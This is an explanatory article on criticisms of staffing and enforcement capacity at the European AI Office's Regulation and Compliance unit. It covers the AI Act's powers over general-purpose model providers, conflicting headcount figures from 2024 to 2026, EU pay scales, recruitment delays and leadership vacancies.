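# Criticisms of staffing and enforcement capacity at the European AI Office's Regulation and Compliance Unit

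## What the Regulation and Compliance Unit does and what powers it has

The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU. These models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, can perform many different tasks and be built into many products. The Office enforces the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Its Regulation and Compliance unit coordinates efforts to apply the law uniformly and handles the legal side of investigations and sanctions. Since early 2024, member states, members of the European Parliament (MEPs), think tanks and journalists have argued that the Office has too few people for this work, hires them too slowly and pays them too little. How far they are right depends partly on how much work the law creates and whether anyone else could do it.

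### The duties of model providers

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider's basic duties are to keep technical documentation ready for the AI Office, inform the businesses that build on its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. A provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. As a rule of thumb, the Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. *Article 53* in the European Commission's edition of the Act exempts open-source models from the documentation duties, but their providers still need the copyright policy and the summary.

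Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause. The Act presumes this risk when a model's training used more than 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. Providers must run evaluations, including adversarial testing, mitigate the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, even if the model is open-source.

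Some of these duties create work for the regulator before anyone suspects a breach. A provider whose model will cross the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, and may argue in the notification that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission then has to judge the technical merits of that argument. Providers can follow the Code of Practice, a voluntary rulebook for meeting the duties, or prove compliance another way, which the Commission must assess case by case.

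### Who enforces what

Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, written for the European Parliament's research service, describes a "hybrid enforcement model" in which the Commission and the member states share the work. However, *Article 88*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, gives the Commission exclusive powers to enforce the duties of model providers and requires it to entrust the task to the AI Office. National authorities may ask the Commission to act, but they cannot open a case against a model provider under these rules themselves, even if the Office has nobody free to take it up.

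National authorities supervise most AI systems, which are finished products such as a tool for sorting job applications. The European Data Protection Supervisor supervises the systems that EU institutions use. The AI Office also supervises some systems, and its share grew in 2026. In its press release *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the European Commission said that success would also depend on member states giving their own authorities adequate resources.

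### The Office and its units

The AI Office is part of DG CONNECT, the European Commission's department for digital policy, not a separate agency. The European Commission (2024) set it up by a decision of January 2024 and made it subject to DG CONNECT's annual management plan, so DG CONNECT controls its posts and budget. Euronews (2024) described the Office as the restructuring of an existing Commission unit for AI. The law firm CMS's *Enforcement of the EU AI Act* identifies the Office as the former Directorate A, with five units from 16 June 2024, numbered A.1 to A.5.

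The European Commission's *European AI Office* page now lists six:

- Excellence in AI and Robotics (A1)
- Regulation and Compliance (A2)
- AI Safety (A3)
- AI Innovation and Policy Coordination (A4)
- AI for Societal Good (A5)
- AI in Health and Life Science, the later addition

The AI Office also has two advisers, one for science and one for international affairs. The Commission says the office has more than 125 staff in total, but that figure includes units that work mainly on research, AI uptake and policy. Units A2 and A3 handle the core of enforcement against model providers.

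According to EUbusiness's report on the Commission's May 2024 announcement, A2 coordinates the regulatory approach across the EU, contributes to investigations and administers sanctions. A3 does the more technical work of identifying the systemic risks of very capable models and working on ways to evaluate and test them.

### The powers, in order

The Commission usually talks to a provider before using its formal powers. Its explanatory page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as the Office's "first tool of choice" and says the formal powers are for cases where dialogue is not enough. The dialogues began in the year before those powers did. They also take staff time, probably a good deal of it from people who can discuss a safety test with the engineers who ran it.

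Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, the Commission has the formal power to request the documentation that a provider must keep and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and mention the fines for a false or incomplete answer.

The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate a model itself, after consulting the AI Board, a body of member state representatives. It may do so when the provider's information is insufficient to assess compliance, or to investigate systemic risks at EU level. The Commission can demand access through an API (a software connection to the model) or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations.

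The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) first made clear in July 2026 how far that access can go. It can include the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission may also require the provider to switch off logging so that the company cannot watch the evaluation. These powers are strong on paper, but exercising them requires people who can specify the right access in a formal decision and then use it.

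Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission may then require a provider to comply with its duties, mitigate a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can require mitigation only if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk. If the provider offers commitments during a structured dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and end the matter.

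Finally, the European Commission can fine model providers if it finds that they intentionally or negligently broke the rules or refused to provide information, give access or take a required measure. The Commission's *Article 101* caps these fines at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher, so the fixed amount matters only for companies with a turnover below EUR 500 million. For a company with a turnover of EUR 10 billion, the cap is EUR 300 million.

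The 7% ceiling quoted in some reporting applies to prohibited practices, such as manipulative systems, which are covered by a different part of the Act. The maximum fine there is EUR 35 million or 7% of turnover. *EU AI Act Enforcement*, a guide by the compliance vendor Sorena, lists the two regimes separately.

Fining a provider is laborious. The Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply, which may run to 50 pages plus annexes. It must also give the provider's outside lawyers and experts access to its file, and settle disputes over which documents contain business secrets. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

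A serious case needs both units. If the Office suspected that a provider had done too little to stop its model from assisting cyberattacks, A3 would have to judge whether the company's test reports settled the question and, if they did not, design and run an evaluation. A2 would have to turn that judgement into a decision that meets the conditions of Article 92, and later turn the results into findings that hold up at a hearing and in court. The Commission cannot order mitigation under Article 93 without the evaluation. Simpler cases need much less from A3, since any lawyer can see that a missing training summary is a breach.

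### The timetable

The Act gave model providers a year in which the duties applied but the Commission could not yet enforce them. In the original text, as given in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113*, the duties apply from 2 August 2025, while Articles 91 to 93 and the fining power in Article 101 apply from the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, later postponed the rules for high-risk systems (those in sensitive fields such as employment, or in regulated products). It did not change the start date of the powers over models, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* pointed out while the proposal was still under negotiation.

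| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Prohibitions of certain AI practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model providers |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers over those providers, including fines; transparency rules for chatbots and deepfakes |
| 2 December 2026 | New prohibitions on AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
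| 2 August 2027 | End of the grace period for models already on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems in regulated products |

### What the Digital Omnibus added

The final text of the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) makes the AI Office the only supervisor of two groups of AI systems. The first is systems that run on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group, such as a chatbot that a model developer sells under its own name. The second is systems that are, or form part of, a very large online platform or search engine. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, and Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* dates this new authority from 2 August, the same day as the Office's powers over models.

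National authorities still supervise some systems in the first group, namely AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, and certain systems that police, border authorities and financial institutions provide. They also supervise businesses that only use a system from either group, unless the business belongs to the provider's corporate group.

For these systems the Office has the powers of a national market surveillance authority. Its officials can enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. It can impose fines, including the 7% maximum if a system under its supervision breaks a prohibition. It can also impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover for each day of delay. The 7% maximum does not apply to breaches of the model duties, but the Office can now impose it on some of the companies that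 have those duties.

The powers came with new obligations. When a national authority sends a reasoned request to act against one of these systems, the Office must answer within four months, either announcing that it will use its powers or explaining why it will not. It will also receive reports of serious incidents with high-risk systems in its remit. It is responsible for checking some high-risk systems before they reach the market, but its role is limited because the Commission must delegate the checks to outside testing bodies, which the provider pays. Most of the high-risk work will not start before December 2027.

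The legislators gave the Office some ways to do more with its staff. It can ask national authorities to carry out inspections on its behalf, and borrow their investigators if they agree. It can also recover the full cost of its work on a breach, including staff costs, from the company responsible. But that money arrives after the work, so it probably could not pay for hiring in advance.

### Kinds of post

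The Omnibus also adds a paragraph to Article 64 that entitles the Office to "adequate resources" for enforcement, "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", which leaves the amount to the annual budget negotiations. The preamble calls more specifically for "a sufficient number of permanent personnel" with technical expertise. A preamble guides interpretation but does not bind the Commission to a particular number or type of post.

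The word "permanent" matters because the Commission employs people on different terms. A permanent official has normally passed an EU-wide competition and can stay for a whole career. The Commission hires contract agents outside that competition, on fixed or limited contracts. A seconded national expert remains an employee of a national administration, which lends the person to the Commission for a limited period. Contracts and secondments can bring in specialists without the competition, but they may end while a case is still running. The Commission has five years from an infringement to impose a fine, and each formal step restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time in court.

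### Work without a case

Much of the Office's work continues when no investigation is open. It drafts guidelines, templates and implementing rules, helps draw up codes of practice and monitors how well they work. It also supports the AI Board, advises national authorities and classifies models with systemic risk. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* put the total at "well over 100 responsibilities". A good part of this work is legal drafting and coordination, which the Commission describes as A2's field, so it probably takes time from the people who would run a case.

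Since the summer of 2026, the Office has also received complaints and reports through three channels. One is for complaints about the systems it supervises, another is for whistleblowers, and the third is for businesses that build on general-purpose models and believe the model's provider has broken the rules. In *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), the European Commission commits to examining the information it receives through this third channel and to telling complainants when a case falls outside its remit.

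The Omnibus added several items with deadlines in 2027. By 1 August the Commission must publish guidelines on how the high-risk rules fit with existing product law, and by 2 August it must adopt rules on where product law can replace parts of the AI Act. Guidance on how providers should monitor high-risk systems after sale, with a template, is due by 2 September.

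## Official headcounts and hiring targets from 2024 to 2026

The Commission, its critics and journalists have published more than a dozen figures for the AI Office's staff since early 2024. Some count the whole Office, some count everyone who works on the AI Act, and others count only the Regulation and Compliance unit (A2) or only the AI Safety unit (A3). A few count posts that the Commission hoped to fill later rather than existing staff.

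### The size of each unit in July 2026

The clearest breakdown of the Office's staff is in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), published three days before the Office's enforcement powers began. It cites a Commission official who put the Office at 145 people, with 34 in unit A2 and 38 in unit A3. Together, the two units had 72 people, about half the Office. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* gives their combined total as 71.

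The figure of 34 seems to be the only one published for A2 alone. The European Commission gives a total on its page about the Office but doesn't break it down by unit. Without an earlier figure for comparison, nobody outside the Commission can tell how fast A2 has grown.

Sources give different staff figures for A3. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, told Parliament in 2026 that the unit had "over 40" staff, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. On 28 July, Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gave 36 for the "evaluation unit", which can only mean A3. The official gave the figure of 38 two days later. In October, Uuk (2026) cited a New York Times figure of about 40 in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

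The difference between 36 and "over 40" is small but unexplained. People may have left between Virkkunen's answer and late July, or Virkkunen may have counted some whom others left out, such as seconded national experts or recruits who had not yet started. The best figure for the end of July is probably 38, because a Commission official gave it along with a figure for A2, and the two add up to roughly the combined total in Politis.

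Leaving out a unit makes a much bigger difference. Stan's headline presents the 36 as the whole enforcement team, but that number excludes the lawyers in A2. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which had publicly urged the Commission to use its powers, told Soares that "only about 35 people work on enforcement". Each unit has about that many people, so Touzet probably counted only one.

The figure of 72 overstates the number of people available for cases, because the same staff also do guidance and coordination work. The Commission has not published how many spend their time supervising and sanctioning companies.

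### The plan of early 2024

The Commission announced the Office on 24 January 2024, and diplomats from the member states questioned it about the plan the following week. Kroet, in *Commission's staffing and financing of AI Office raises eyebrows in capitals*, reported from minutes of the meeting that the Commission said it would need about 100 people. It wanted to recruit 80 from elsewhere and transfer 20 internally, and to pay for this by reshuffling the Digital Europe Programme, a fund for projects in fields such as cybersecurity and supercomputing.

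Denmark, Finland and Sweden were among the countries that asked how the Commission would redistribute the money and wanted reassurance that the Office would have enough staff. The Commission replied that it had not counted on additional financing within the EU's long-term budget for 2021 to 2027, which explained why it had to take the money from an existing programme. In Kroet's account, the reply did not settle which projects would lose funding or whether 100 people would be enough.

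Timing was part of the difficulty. The long-term budget was already running when the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The German government's *Einrichtung eines AI Offices zur Umsetzung des AI Acts* notes that the original proposal contained no rules for general-purpose models. Negotiators added those rules, which created the need for a supervisor, when the money was already assigned to other purposes.

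By May 2024 the planned number had grown. Law Society Gazette's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024) reported that the Office would have more than 140 staff when it began work on 16 June. It had far fewer, so either the Gazette mistook a longer-term plan for the opening strength or the Commission missed its own target. A year after the launch, data.europa.eu's *The European AI Office* still described a team of "more than 100 experts". Virkkunen's figure of "more than 140" came in 2026, about two years after the plan.

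### Voss and the 80 promised posts

Axel Voss, a German MEP who had helped negotiate the AI Act, made the best-known criticism of these numbers in December 2024. In *Getting serious about AI rules*, Voss (2024) counted about 85 people in the Office, only around 30 of whom worked specifically on implementing the Act. He said the Commission had promised in December 2023 to add 80 staff for implementation, but had spread them across the whole Office, including international coordination and AI for societal good. He called these important tasks that deserved their own resources.

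The figures support part of this. Even if all 30 were new recruits, at least 50 of the 80 promised posts were either vacant or used for other work. Voss mainly attributed the gap to other work, but vacancies probably account for a large share of it. The Office had taken over an existing directorate, with staff who already worked on research and policy. If 80 newcomers had joined by December 2024, only five of the 85 staff would have been there before, which is hard to believe.

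It is also unclear what the Commission had promised. The minutes Kroet saw link the 80 outside recruits to the whole Office, which was to coordinate AI policy as well as supervise models, while Voss links them to the Act. If the minutes are more accurate, the Commission did not break a promise by placing some recruits in other units, though enforcement was thinly staffed either way.

That month's hiring notices support the complaint that staff are spread across units. *Job opportunities at the European AI Office for Legal and Policy backgrounds* (European Commission, 2024) invited lawyers and policy officers to apply for posts in any of five units, only two of which enforce the rules for models. The Commission had opened calls for technology specialists and administrative assistants in March and was still recruiting for those posts nine months later. Voss added that nobody knew how many posts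 the new calls would fill. Transformer later attributed slow hiring partly to the shortage of experts who hold EU citizenship and are willing to move to Brussels.

### Two shares that cannot be compared

According to Voss's figures, 30 of 85 people (35%) worked on the AI Act. According to Virkkunen's 2026 answer, 40 of 140 (29%) were in the AI Safety unit. Together, these figures look like evidence that the Commission moved people away from enforcement as its powers approached.

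The two figures are not comparable, because the 30 covers everyone working on the Act, including lawyers, while the 40 covers A3 alone. A fairer comparison for 2026 counts both A2 and A3, which have 72 of the Office's 145 staff, or 50%. If Voss's 30 corresponds roughly to the two units in 2024, their staff grew 2.4-fold, from 30 to 72, while the rest of the Office grew by about a third, from 55 to 73. On that reading, A2 and A3 account for 42 of the 60 staff the Office gained.

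This estimate is rough because Voss gave rounded numbers without a source, and some of the 30 may have worked in other units. But the change is large enough that the criticism about spreading new staff too widely fits 2024 much better than the period since. The Commission may have responded to its critics, or it may have hired as the deadlines approached.

### The extra posts for the Digital Omnibus

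*EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported in November 2025 that the Office planned to hire another 53 people to help centralise enforcement and run a regulatory sandbox. A regulatory sandbox is a supervised environment in which companies can test AI systems before selling them.

Two weeks later the Commission published its proposal for the amendments that the European Parliament and Council of the EU went on to adopt as the Digital Omnibus. The financial statement attached to it shows that 53 was the estimated need, in full-time equivalents, and not the number of recruits. The Office would cover 15 by moving its own staff and needed 38 more people. (Some budget notes in the statement have 48 additional staff, which probably includes ten external staff among the 15.)

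The 15 staff were to be five contract agents with legal or procedural expertise, five officials, three contract agents for the sandbox and two people for IT tools. The Commission wrote that it could not spare more because its staff were already fully occupied with implementing the Act. Redeploying these 15 would therefore take time from existing work.

In the same financial statement, the Commission described current staff levels as "only sufficient for the current scope of supervision". It therefore accepted that the Office could not take on the new systems without recruits, but maintained that it could handle its original tasks. The critics disputed the second point, and the statement contains no workload calculation to support it. The figure of 53 also does not seem to be based on a count of the systems the Office would have to supervise, since the Commission listed the number of systems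 as something to monitor later.

The money was again to come from the Digital Europe Programme, a funding source that had worried member states in 2024. The Commission budgeted EUR 2.4 million for contract staff and seconded experts in the second half of 2026, and EUR 4.9 million for 2027. At the end of July 2026, the 38 posts were still a proposal, and Soares reported that they depended on the negotiations over the EU's 2027 budget.

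The Associated Press story *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) described the 38 as people who were joining the Office and would begin monitoring AI companies. The European Commission's announcement on the start of enforcement contains no staff figure. McNeil's figure almost certainly refers to the proposed posts.

Similarly, in a July 2026 recruitment call, the European Commission (2026) expected about 40 openings in 2027 for contract agents, who would work as technology specialists, legal officers, operations specialists and paralegals. It reserved the right to postpone or stop the recruitment, depending partly on negotiations over the long-term budget for 2028 to 2034. According to Politis, the posts are for A2 and A3. They are probably the same 38 posts, rounded up to 40, so adding the two figures would count them twice.

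If the Commission fills all the posts and nobody leaves, the two units will have about 110 people. That is still far below the 200 that Voss wanted by the end of 2025, or the 160 for model supervision by 2030 that the think tank Pour Demain recommended, according to Lawfare. The Commission also justified the 38 posts by the new work on AI systems, so the new staff would relieve the people who supervise models only if the Office used them more flexibly than the proposal suggested.

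### The figures by date

| Date | Figure | What it counts | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week of 29 January 2024 | About 100 | Planned staff, whole Office | Commission, in minutes seen by Kroet |
| May 2024 | More than 140 | Planned staff, whole Office | Commission, reported by Law Society Gazette |
| December 2024 | About 85 | Whole Office | Voss |
| December 2024 | About 30 | People working on the AI Act | Voss |
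| Mid-2025 | More than 100 | Whole Office | data.europa.eu |
| Undated, still online after 7 May 2026 | More than 125 | Whole Office | European Commission |
| November 2025 | 53 | Full-time equivalents needed for new tasks, 38 of them additional | Commission, in its Omnibus proposal |
| 2026, before August | More than 140 | Whole Office | Virkkunen, reported by Pisonero Hernández |
| 2026, before August | Over 40 | A3 | Virkkunen, reported by Pisonero Hernández |
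| 28 July 2026 | 36 | "Evaluation unit" (A3) | Stan |
| 30 July 2026 | 145 | Whole Office | Commission official, to Soares |
| 30 July 2026 | 34 | A2 | Commission official, to Soares |
| 30 July 2026 | 38 | A3 | Commission official, to Soares |
| 31 July 2026 | 38 | Proposed extra posts, described as a new team | McNeil |
| Around 1 August 2026 | 71 | A2 and A3 together | Politis |
| July 2026 | About 40 | Contract posts expected in 2027 | European Commission |

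The number 38 appears twice for July 2026 with unrelated meanings: the current staff of A3, and the extra posts that the Commission wants.

### What parliamentarians asked and learned

Written parliamentary questions are one of the few ways to get staff figures from the executive on the record, but the early questions did not produce any. In *Selection procedure for and profile of the director*, Van Sparrentak, Hahn and Voss (2024) asked the Commission how it would choose the head of the AI Office. They wanted an international expert with a deep understanding of the technology, but did not ask about the number of staff.

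The CDU/CSU group in the German Bundestag cited the plan for up to 100 staff and asked whether Germany would get a share of the posts matching its economic weight. The government replied in March 2024 that the Commission would begin recruiting soon and worked with guideline values, not fixed national quotas. The government gave no headcount, and the group had not asked whether 100 people would be enough.

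In June 2025, Virkkunen (2025), in *Answer for question E-001868/25*, gave a target of 202 full-time equivalents by the end of that year. This target is probably for the team that enforces the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, rather than for the AI Office. It closely matches the 200 staff promised for that team by the same date, which Voss had mentioned six months earlier.

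After news about Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, Polish MEP Piotr Müller asked how many officials worked on advanced models and whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on them. Around the same time, officials inside the AI Office thought it was understaffed, according to a Politico report cited in IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

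Virkkunen answered the first part by saying that A3 had over 40 people, most of them with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. On capacity, Pisonero Hernández reported that Virkkunen pointed to support from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and to the powers that would make access to models compulsory from August. The reported answer includes no estimate of how many people the Office would need to use that access, and no figure for A2.

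## Testimony and pay figures on recruitment

In autumn 2025 the AI Office still had fewer staff than the Commission had planned, and Transformer investigated why. It blamed low pay, slow hiring and pressure to balance nationalities. Its main interviewees were Michael McNamara, an Irish MEP who had worked on the AI Act; András Baneth, a consultant who specialises in EU staffing; Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce risks from new technologies; and Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface. (The Future of Life Institute also funds Transformer's publisher, as the article disclosed.)

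These people know the obstacles well, but none of them recruits for the Office. The article also quotes no candidate who turned down a job there, so the testimony can't show how many recruits the Office loses to each obstacle. Job adverts give more precise information about pay and conditions, but not how many people applied or refused an offer.

### What the jobs pay

Recent postings offered between $55,000 and $120,000 a year, according to Transformer. At the exchange rate the article uses elsewhere, that is about €46,500 to €101,000. This range is roughly consistent with the EU's official pay scale in the Official Journal of the European Union's *2025 annual update of the remuneration and pensions of the officials* (2025). Contract agents' starting grade depends on experience. The experience thresholds below come from the European Defence Agency's *Remuneration* (2025), and the Commission's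 are probably the same.

| Post | Starting grade | Basic pay per month | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract agent, under 5 years' experience | FG IV, grade 13 | €4,449 | €53,000 |
| Contract agent, 5 to 17 years | FG IV, grade 14 | €5,034 | €60,000 |
| Contract agent, 17 years or more | FG IV, grade 16 | €6,445 | €77,000 |
| Temporary agent, usual minimum | AD5 | €6,153 | €74,000 |
| Temporary agent, higher grade | AD7 | €7,876 | €95,000 |
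| Temporary agent, exceptional cases | AD8 | €8,911 | €107,000 |
| Lead scientific adviser | AD13 | €16,523 | €198,000 |

FG IV is the highest group of contract agents, and AD is the grade series for administrators. Temporary agents fill vacant posts for a limited time.

The bottom of Transformer's range is below the starting pay for FG IV, perhaps because the range includes assistants or uses an older exchange rate. Most applicants could not earn the top of the range. An engineer with ten years' experience who joins as a contract agent, for example, starts at about €60,000. The lead scientific adviser, however, earns nearly twice Transformer's maximum.

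Basic pay can understate what staff take home, because they pay a tax to the EU instead of national income tax on their salaries and may receive substantial allowances for moving abroad and raising children. AMLA, the EU's anti-money-laundering authority in Frankfurt, uses the same pay scale and estimates that a new FG IV contract agent on €4,449 a month keeps about €3,856 before allowances. For the technology specialists sought in March 2024, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The AI Office is hiring* estimated net pay of €4,180 a month for someone with two years' experience who moved to Brussels with a partner. The estimate rose to €4,670 for someone with more than five years' experience, and to €6,170 if they also had two small children.

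McNamara told Transformer that these would be good salaries in any member state and almost any other sector, but that they could not compete with what AI experts earn. Transformer reported that technical staff at top AI companies can easily earn seven figures, and that a few earn hundreds of millions of dollars. A package of $1 million is about 14 times the starting pay of the engineer with ten years' experience, so no tax advantage could make up the difference.

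However, the Office can also recruit from universities and other public bodies, which employ people who can evaluate models, and Transformer itself called the pay decent by academic standards. The higher pay at top AI companies explains why the Office will rarely attract their senior engineers, but not why it would struggle to hire a postdoctoral researcher.

### Fixed pay scales

Baneth said that rigid pay scales leave the Commission little room to attract people from the private sector. The European Commission's *Make a difference* (2025), a May notice for a legal team leader in A2, supports this. The Commission wanted at least five years of legal experience, including four in a leading role, and preferably a doctorate. Yet an outsider would normally start at AD5 unless a recruitment competition in the field set another grade. The Commission could offer AD6 or AD7, partly in response to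 the labour market, and AD8 only in "very exceptional circumstances".

Moving from AD5 to AD7 raises basic pay by 28%. That might persuade a lawyer from a national regulator, but is unlikely to persuade someone with an offer from a leading AI company. Of the explanations in Transformer's article, pay has the best documentary support.

The European Commission's *Make a difference* (2025), a December notice for another team leader in A2, advertises a first contract of up to four years, compared with one to three in May. Starting grades for outsiders hardly changed, at AD5 to AD7 with higher grades only in exceptional cases.

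### Months of waiting

According to Uuk, hiring takes so long that potential recruits accept other jobs while they wait. Uuk gave no numbers, but the Commission's timetable makes this plausible. Applications for the technology posts closed on 27 March 2024, and the Future of Life Institute wrote on its website artificialintelligenceact.eu that it expected interviews from late spring to autumn. Some applicants could therefore expect to wait about six months for an interview, and the Commission was still filling these posts in December.

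Candidates for contract agent posts register in a central EU database and separately express interest in a specific job. If the Commission considers a candidate a good match, the candidate takes a multiple-choice test and has an interview. The successful candidate must also pass a medical check. For temporary posts such as A2's team leaders, the Commission first advertises internally and to people who have passed an EU competition. These candidates have priority, and the Commission can recruit an outsider only if none of them is the best fit.

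Complaints about slow recruitment began well before Transformer's article. In spring 2024, Digital Watch's *Leadership vacancy stalls EU AI office development* reported that the Office was "understaffed and leaderless" and that three MEPs were unhappy with the progress and transparency of recruitment. Officials replied that preparations were on track. A year later, *EU AI Act Enforcement Hampered By Lack of Funding, Expertise* (Riley, 2025) reported a prediction by Kai Zenner, an adviser to the MEP Axel Voss, that authorities would need at least two to three years to build the capacity to regulate. That would put readiness in mid-2027 at the earliest. Zenner was speaking mainly about national authorities but said the Commission faced the same scramble for talent.

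Hiring also takes up A2's time, because the unit helps to coordinate staffing for the whole Office. The European Commission's *Make a difference* (2026), published just before the enforcement powers began, advertised for an administrative assistant in A2 whose main tasks might include helping to recruit the lawyers, technologists and others needed to supervise AI systems. The Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) set an application deadline of 8 September 2026 for contract posts planned for 2027, so some successful applicants could wait more than a year to start.

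### Citizenship and nationality

The Commission's recruitment rules require applicants for these posts to be EU citizens, which excludes many qualified people. The UK AISI, by contrast, can hire people of nearly all nationalities for many technical roles. Pal told Transformer that the pool of European AI talent is very small, so the Office would struggle to fill more posts even if it had the money for them. Neither Pal nor Transformer estimated how many suitable Europeans there are.

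EU institutions can make exceptions to employ non-EU nationals under certain conditions, as the Commission pointed out in 2023 when it chose Fiona Scott Morton, an American, as its chief competition economist. She withdrew after a political backlash that included criticism from the French president. Kroet (2025), in *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI despite dozens of applications*, recalled this case and reported that the Commission would prefer a European for the adviser's post. The Commission has good reason to avoid another exception in a job that involves supervising American companies.

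The European Commission has been more flexible about outside advice, recruiting 60 independent experts, some from outside the EU, for the scientific panel that advises the Office on the risks of AI models. These experts can help assess a model, but they are not staff and cannot run a case.

Transformer reported that pressure to maintain a balance between the 27 EU nationalities had slowed hiring further. Baneth doubted that any formal requirement existed but suspected "an implicit political desire" for diverse perspectives. In its notices for A2, the Commission encourages people from under-represented countries to apply, but it also promises to recruit on merit and to reserve no posts for any nationality. Informal pressure may still affect who gets a job, but there is no documented case of it delaying an appointment at the Office, and this is the weakest explanation for the slow hiring.

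### Brussels

Pal said that sought-after European experts often move to the United States for higher pay or settle in European AI centres such as London, Paris and Amsterdam rather than Brussels. Baneth also said that willingness to live in Brussels is one of the requirements that reduce the number of candidates. The Commission's notices for A2 and A3 all list Brussels as the place of work, although they mention teleworking.

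The European Commission (2024) made one exception, for an AI policy officer in San Francisco who would support the Office from outside. The officer was to monitor developments among providers and help arrange inspections. That puts one official near the companies, but an engineer in Paris who wants to work for A3 would still have to move.

The effect of location is hard to separate from that of pay, since someone who would refuse €60,000 in Brussels might accept €200,000 there. The Office has also recruited people from some of the places that Pal described as competitors.

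### Who joined and who left

Transformer also reported recruiting successes. The Commission recruited 27 technology specialists in two rounds that began in March and July 2024. Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and the research organisation RAND, was the AI Safety unit's first member. Simon Möller came from Google and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the UK AISI. Pisonero Hernández reported that most of the unit's staff had technical backgrounds by 2026.

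These recruits weaken the claim that the Office cannot attract any technical experts. They are also consistent with McNamara's point about pay, since only one of the three came from a leading AI company. Three recruits are too few to prove anything, and Transformer probably picked them because their backgrounds were impressive.

The July round may have been the European Commission's (2024) call for seconded national experts, which offered six posts for technology specialists, seven for lawyers and seven for policy specialists, initially for one year. If so, at least 21 of the 27 technologists came through the March round. Secondment partly avoids the EU pay scale, but national administrations have to be willing to lend their experts.

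At least two people left the Office for the UK AISI in 2025, according to LinkedIn profiles that Transformer checked. Their reasons are unknown. The Commission has not published a turnover rate, so it isn't clear whether two departures were unusual.

### Lawyers and policy officers

Most of this testimony concerns engineers, who work mainly in A3. A2 needs more lawyers and policy officers, and the Commission pays them on the same scale as engineers. The 2026 call places both technology specialists and legal officers in FG IV. A legal officer with a master's degree needs at least two years' experience in EU digital, competition or product safety law, including practical work on compliance or investigations. That experience can come from advising companies, so A2 partly competes with law firms and the legal departments of the companies it supervises.

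The pay gap is probably smaller for A2. Senior lawyers in private practice can earn far more than €60,000, but few employers offer junior regulatory lawyers packages close to those AI companies offer leading researchers. Brussels is also a good place to recruit specialists in EU law, and the citizenship rule excludes fewer of them. Nobody quoted by Transformer said that pay made it hard for A2 to attract lawyers.

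Slow hiring and short contracts affect both units. A new contract agent gets one year at first and at most six in total, which is a poor offer for a lawyer with a permanent job. The Commission opened its general call for legal and policy officers nine months after its first call for technologists, so at least some of A2's early shortage may be due to the later call rather than a lack of interest among lawyers.

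Not every vacancy in A2 is for enforcement. In December 2025, the unit sought a team leader to run communications for the whole Office, and the post required a degree in communication or journalism.

### Leadership vacancies

The Commission announced the Office in January 2024 but did not name its head for four months. In mid-May, Table.Media's *AI Office* (2024) reported that Roberto Viola, the head of DG CONNECT, would not discuss the selection. Some MEPs had asked for an international expert with deep technical knowledge, but Euronews reported that on 29 May the Commission chose Lucilla Sioli, its director for AI and digital industry and an EU official since 1997.

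By 17 June the Commission had named the heads of four units, including Kilian Gross at A2, who had coordinated AI policy in DG CONNECT. Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission's AI Office* (2024) listed the remaining vacancies as the head of AI Safety and the chief scientific adviser, and reported that no announcement was expected before the summer. Four days earlier, Table.Media's *Executive Moves* (2024) had repeated a report that Dragoș Tudorache, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators on the AI Act, would run AI Safety.

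But that post stayed empty for 18 months. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* on 19 December 2025 that it had gone to Matthieu Delescluse, who had two decades of experience in digital policy. A3 therefore had no permanent head at any point while the Office was preparing the Code of Practice, or when model providers' duties took effect.

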